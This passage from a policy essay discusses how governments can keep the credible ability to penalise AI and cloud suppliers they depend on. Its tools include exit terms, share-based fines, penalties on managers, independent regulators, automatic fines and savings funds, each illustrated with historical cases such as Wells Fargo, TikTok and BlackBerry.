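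It is also unclear how many AI services the rules cover, according to NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026). In November, the Dutch regulator was still taking comments on draft guidance that includes a 28-question contract checklist, according to Rijo's *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (2026). The EU is negotiating amendments that would expressly allow penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early and exempt some older contracts, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

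In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop exit fees for a switching period of at least 180 days and to lower fees for customers who use another cloud in parallel. The CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026) says the effectiveness of these changes "remains to be seen" and finds no material progress on Microsoft's licensing terms. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work needed to switch, at least to some degree.

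A proposed EU law would exclude foreign providers from parts of the cloud and AI market. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports on a study that puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study, which attributes 69% of the law's impact to redesigning and rewriting software. Agencies could avoid some of that work by writing new software to run on more than one cloud. A government that only wants to be able to punish its suppliers can spend far less, because it needs public computing capacity for hospitals and benefits but not for every office.

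### Penalties for owners and managers

In February 2018, after staff at Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the US Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets. The limit lasted more than seven years, and the branches stayed open throughout. A regulator could let an AI company keep serving its present customers but forbid it to take new ones. A benefits office that already used the company's AI would notice no change, but the owners would lose the growth that investors had paid for.

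The law professor John Coffee proposed in 1981 that courts fine companies in shares instead of cash. Suppose an AI company has a billion shares worth $100 each, and a court makes it issue 111 million new ones to a fund for victims. The fund now owns 10% of the company, and each old share falls to about $90. The existing owners lose about $10 billion, but the company keeps all its cash for chips and wages. New investors may demand better terms if they fear another such fine. The state shouldn't keep the shares, because it would lose money whenever it punished the company again.

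Regulators and companies can also make managers pay. In 2013 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) took about £300 million out of bonuses to cover American fines for rigging interest rates. In 2023 a British regulator fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620. He had failed to make sure a supplier was ready before TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which then broke down.

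It is hard to test whether personal penalties deter better than corporate fines, because authorities often impose both. Some of the best evidence on personal liability comes from New England banks between 1867 and 1880, which Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). New marital property laws protected part of a banker's household wealth if the banker married after the law passed. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, were more likely to break lending rules and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. So managers with more to lose were more careful, though the study doesn't compare their liability with a fine on the bank. In *What Works?* (2016), a review of research on corporate crime, Schell-Busey and three co-authors found little effect from punishment alone and a clearer effect where authorities combined several measures.

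Personal penalties lose their force if the company or an insurer pays them, so the law has to forbid that. Personal penalties may also deter capable people from taking the job, or encourage managers to avoid asking awkward questions. And a government can come to see a manager as indispensable too, as Trump did with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

A court-appointed monitor, who checks whether a company keeps its promises, disrupts even less. But a monitor can only report, so prosecutors still have to act. In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to a fraud charge over its 737 MAX aircraft and accept a monitor, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case in return for payments, safety spending and a compliance consultant.

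### Taking the choice away from ministers

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that a government that cannot keep its promise of low inflation should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The same idea applies to the enforcement game. A regulator who gives the harm of 15 three times its normal weight compares 45 with a disruption of 40 and punishes the company, even without a second supplier. A company that expects this obeys, so the disruption never happens. But if the company breaks the rule anyway, perhaps by mistake, the country suffers a disruption of 40 to stop a harm of 15.

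Such a regulator needs protection from politicians. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission's chairman also co-chairs the president's AI task force.

Penalties are also more believable when the officials who punish an industry are not the ones who buy from it or collect money from it. Until 2010, a single American agency collected royalties from offshore oil companies and inspected their rigs. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge spill, the government split the agency into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. Inspectors without revenue targets are freer to close a rig, even when closing it would do more harm than good.

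Making a penalty automatic doesn't remove the pressure to waive it. In 2011 the EU decided that fines on euro countries with excessive deficits would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against them. When Spain and Portugal became liable in 2016, the European Commission recommended cancelling the fines, and the governments agreed.

The US Congress set a fixed deadline in a 2024 law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025 or have the app removed from American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and TikTok was unavailable in the US for less than a day. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and kept extending the reprieve until a sale closed a year later, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%. The law did lead to a sale, but the government was unwilling to cut off an app with about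 170 million American users. Governments would probably be more willing to enforce an automatic fine than an automatic shutdown.

Private lawsuits partly avoid the problem, because people who sue over their own losses have no reason to spare government offices from disruption. In 2005 a patent holder was close to winning an order to shut down most BlackBerry email service in the United States. The Justice Department asked the court to protect service for federal employees, who relied on it. BlackBerry's maker still paid $612.5 million to settle the case in 2006. But a legislature can end such suits if it needs the defendants badly enough. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against phone companies that helped the government wiretap Americans without warrants, and Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity in 2008.

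### Budgets that can bear a penalty

Norway pays the state's oil income into a fund and aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year. Suppose a country saved $10 billion a year in AI-related tax this way. If a penalty halved those receipts, the fund would receive $5 billion less, but the next budget would shrink by only $150 million. A country that spent the tax as it arrived would have a $5 billion gap in its budget. But the saving country could spend only $300 million of the tax in the first year.

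Few governments are that patient. Alberta began saving 30% of its resource income in 1976, halved the share in 1983 and stopped in 1987, after oil prices fell. In 2014, California's voters approved a rule that makes the state save part of its capital gains tax in good years, but the required saving stops once the reserve reaches 10% of general tax revenue. The state's budget watchdog modelled a stock market crash, and even a full reserve would cover only about one year of the lost revenue.

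A government that owns shares in a company can at least have a body separate from the regulator hold them. Britain held its majority stake in RBS this way when two regulators fined the bank £56 million in 2014 for a computer failure that had affected more than 6.5 million customers. The US government has no such separation for its stake in Intel.

### What has to come first

| Measure | Main cost | Can it wait until the state depends on a company? |
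|---|---|---|
| Tested second supplier | Higher prices, and some work for a weaker model | No |
| Exit terms and portable data | Fewer or dearer bids | No, because the supplier then has little reason to agree |
| Public computing capacity | Chips and staff that may stand idle | No |
| Saving volatile receipts | Less to spend now | No |
| Penalties on owners and managers | Dearer capital and harder recruitment | Yes, for later offences |
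| Independent enforcers | Some penalties that do more harm than good | Yes, though the company may resist |
| Automatic fines | Harsh treatment of minor breaches | Yes, though the company may resist |

Agencies have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract. A supplier that offers its model for a dollar to win an agency's business would probably also agree to hand over the records in a standard format. Buying jointly with other agencies can bring further concessions, but NORDIA Law warns that larger shared contracts also make lock-in more expensive. Most AI rules focus on a later period, from deployment onwards, according to a survey cited in *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026).

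A government that already depends on one supplier can postpone a penalty instead of dropping it, as New York's financial regulator did with BNP Paribas. The benefits office could use a 14-month delay to change suppliers, which would cut the disruption cost from 40 to 10. The company would spend those months lobbying for a pardon, so the regulator should collect a fine immediately and have a court set the date of the suspension.
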